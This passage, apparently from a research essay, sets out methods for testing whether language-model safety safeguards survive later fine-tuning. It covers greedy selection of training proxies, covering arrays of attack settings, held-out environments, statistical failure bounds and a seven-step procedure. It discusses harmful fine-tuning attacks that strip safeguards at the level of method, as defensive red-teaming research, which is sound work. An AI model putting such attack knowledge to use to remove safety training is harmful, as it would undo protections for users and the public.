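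The loop resembles what the TAR researchers did when they added the two-stage attack to training, but they could not have claimed the bound because they chose their attacks by hand. The loop uses all the data, which matters when observations are scarce. With later trainings, by contrast, another environment takes almost no effort to write but a great deal of compute to run. In the example, the loop needs 585 test runs because it repeats the tests after every retraining. A developer who trained on the same five environments and then passed 21 fresh random draws would have the same 13% bound.

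Dietrich and colleagues found a similar advantage for fresh tests in two problems that involved predicting which states a physical system could reach. For a chaotic oscillator, a version of the scenario approach used all 3,000 simulated outcomes and gave a failure bound of 3.5% after 22 minutes of computing. Fitting the prediction to half the outcomes and testing it on the other half gave a bound of 1.8% in about 15 seconds. For fine-tuning, it seems best to use failures to guide which environments go on the training list, and to rely on fresh draws for the guarantee.

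### Choosing proxies by what they add

Choosing training environments at random is inefficient, since many will teach the model the same thing. To learn which futures each candidate environment protects against, the developer hardens a separate copy of the model against each candidate, puts every copy through every future on a list of plausible ones, and records which copies keep the safety property in each future.

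Here is an invented example with three candidates and eight futures:

| Hardened against | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| C | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A developer with room for two proxies can choose greedily, starting with A and then adding the candidate that covers the most futures A misses. A and B cover five futures each, but they share four, so B would add only one, for a total of six. C would add three, so the developer takes C, and A and C together cover all eight.

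Greedy selection never does very badly. Suppose the best possible set of $k$ proxies covers $M$ futures, and the greedy list so far covers $M-g$. The best set would add at least the missing $g$, so at least one of its $k$ members would add $g/k$ or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much as that member, which shrinks the gap by a factor of $1-1/k$ or better. After $k$ choices, the list covers at least

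$$\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\Big]M$$

futures, or 75% of the best possible number for two proxies and never less than 63% for any $k$.

Futures also differ in how much a failure would matter. The developer can give each future a weight, for example its probability times the harm, and add up the weights instead of counting futures. If future 6 has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, then A scores 5, B scores 14 and C scores 12. The greedy method now picks B and then C, for a total of 16 out of 17, while the best pair, A and C, scores 17. Weights based on probability make sense for customers, but an attacker will pick whichever future is left uncovered, so for attackers the developer should look at the worst uncovered future instead of the total.

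The guarantee holds only if a model hardened against both A and C survives everything that either copy survived, which may not be true. Image classifiers lost some of their resistance to one attack when they also had to resist another, while TAR's protection against one more attack type extended to many others. The result could therefore be better or worse than expected from the table, so the developer has to harden a model against the chosen pair and test again.

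Published tables can only partly replace making one. The matrix of 65 models and 11 attacks by Che and colleagues shows which attacks have similar effects, but its models differ in their unlearning method, not in which attacks they trained on. The closest match is probably a study of image classifiers by Kang and colleagues, which trained against one attack at a time and tested on others. A table can also be useless because everything in it fails. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings of each attack, the average harmfulness after the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning was between 0.76 and 0.84. Nearly every cell would therefore fail a strict pass mark, and the developer could not tell the attacks apart. Milder versions of the attacks, or scores instead of passes and failures, would show the differences.

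Filling the table takes a lot of compute. With one seed per combination, testing three hardened copies on eight futures takes 24 fine-tuning runs, on top of three rounds of safety training. Developers could start with short runs or a smaller model, but the results may differ from those for full runs on the model they plan to use.

### Combinations of settings

A list of futures still needs values for the learning rate, the optimizer and all the other settings, and there are far too many combinations to run. Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that have many options. Most of the faults they trace involve only one or two options at a time, so they use covering arrays, which are lists of tests in which every combination of values for any two options appears at least once. With three settings of two values each, there are eight possible runs, but four are enough:

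| Data | Weights trained | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | LoRA | Low |
| Benign | All | High |
| Harmful | LoRA | High |
| Harmful | All | Low |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations of their values. The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. For six settings with five values each, 25 of the 15,625 possible runs are enough to cover every pair of values. A seventh setting requires only a few more runs.

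The order of training stages can be one of the settings. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests its defence with 1,600 steps on school mathematics followed by 400 steps on harmful examples, and also with the two stages reversed. A developer could treat "harmful data first" and "harmful data last" as two values and use the array to combine them with different optimizers and learning rates.

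An array that covers every pair of settings can still miss combinations of three, and it leaves out any setting that nobody listed. The four runs above never combine harmful data, LoRA and a low learning rate, and a safeguard might fail only with that combination. Covering all triples of these settings would take all eight runs. A faulty pair of options usually makes a program fail every time, but a safeguard may fail with one random seed and hold with the next, so passing once doesn't establish that it will hold for that combination. Testing pairs also assumes that safeguards, like programs, break because of one or two settings. Some evidence supports this, such as TAR's trouble with LoRA, where the main differences from training were the length of the attack and the weights it changed.

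A covering array is a good way to look for failures with few environments. But because the developer constructs the array instead of drawing environments at random, 25 passes on it do not justify the 95% confidence upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate that 25 random passes would.

### A procedure

These methods fit together in the following order. Some of the steps have experiments or proofs behind them, and others are judgment.

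1. Name the kind of future. The developer decides whether the safeguard has to survive the company's own later training, customers' jobs or an attacker, and sets the lowest acceptable safety level $s$ before the first run. This is judgment, and the later steps depend on it, because random draws suit customers and a search suits attackers.

2. List the axes. Experiments support including the data, the objective, the learning rate, the length, the choice of weights to train and the order of stages, since each has changed the outcome in at least some models. No evidence can show that the list is complete. Few developers would have listed rescaling the attention weights before Rosati and colleagues tried it.

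3. Separate the training proxies from the held-out ones before safety training starts. The case of TAR, whose test attacks accidentally reused data orders from training, is good evidence that the separation needs checking in the actual batches. It is better to hold out whole datasets and training methods than only new seeds. How different a held-out environment has to be is judgment.

4. Choose training proxies by added coverage, and include the case of no later training. The greedy guarantee is a theorem about the table. The futures in the table and their weights are judgment, and whether protection against the chosen proxies adds up is something the developer has to measure.

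5. Attack the hardened model and add what breaks it. The support for this comes mainly from TAR, where adding the two-stage attack also improved resistance to most of the others. That is one case, and an addition could also weaken protection elsewhere, so the developer should repeat the earlier tests after each one. When to stop adding is judgment.

6. Replace spent test environments. Once a failure has led to a change in the safeguard, that environment belongs with the training proxies, and a fresh one has to take its place. The jailbreak experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues are strong evidence for this, since a retrained model resisted almost all the old held-out prompts but still gave way to many prompts from a new search.

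7. Record the budget. The record should include every run, with the failures and abandoned versions, as well as the number of seeds and settings per attack and the length of the longest run. The re-tests of published defences support this step, because the results often depended on exactly these details.

Repeated testing can let a faulty safeguard pass by chance, even when every test uses fresh environments. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a safeguard, each on 59 new random draws, and every version still fails in 5% of futures. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten will. A developer who plans for up to ten versions can divide the permitted 5% error among them, which raises the number of passes each version needs from 59 to 104. If the number of versions or draws is open-ended, the developer needs a bound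 that allows for continual checking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs one for the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid after every draw, so a tester can check the results at any time and decide whether to continue.

A fine-tuning service with enough computing time for 120 runs might reasonably use 24 for a table like the one above, 37 for attacks on the hardened model and 59 for a single final test. The 59 follows from the bound, and the other two numbers are guesses. The runs in the final test should be drawn from a distribution that resembles customers' real jobs, which the service can estimate from its records.

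For open weights, most of those 59 runs would be better used to search for attacks. No number of passes would then give a failure rate, so the developer should report the strongest attack the safeguard withstood, its length, and the number of settings tried. Zloczower and colleagues stress that only the attacker controls the fine-tuning budget, and such a report would help readers judge how much more fine-tuning an attacker would have to do than the developer did.
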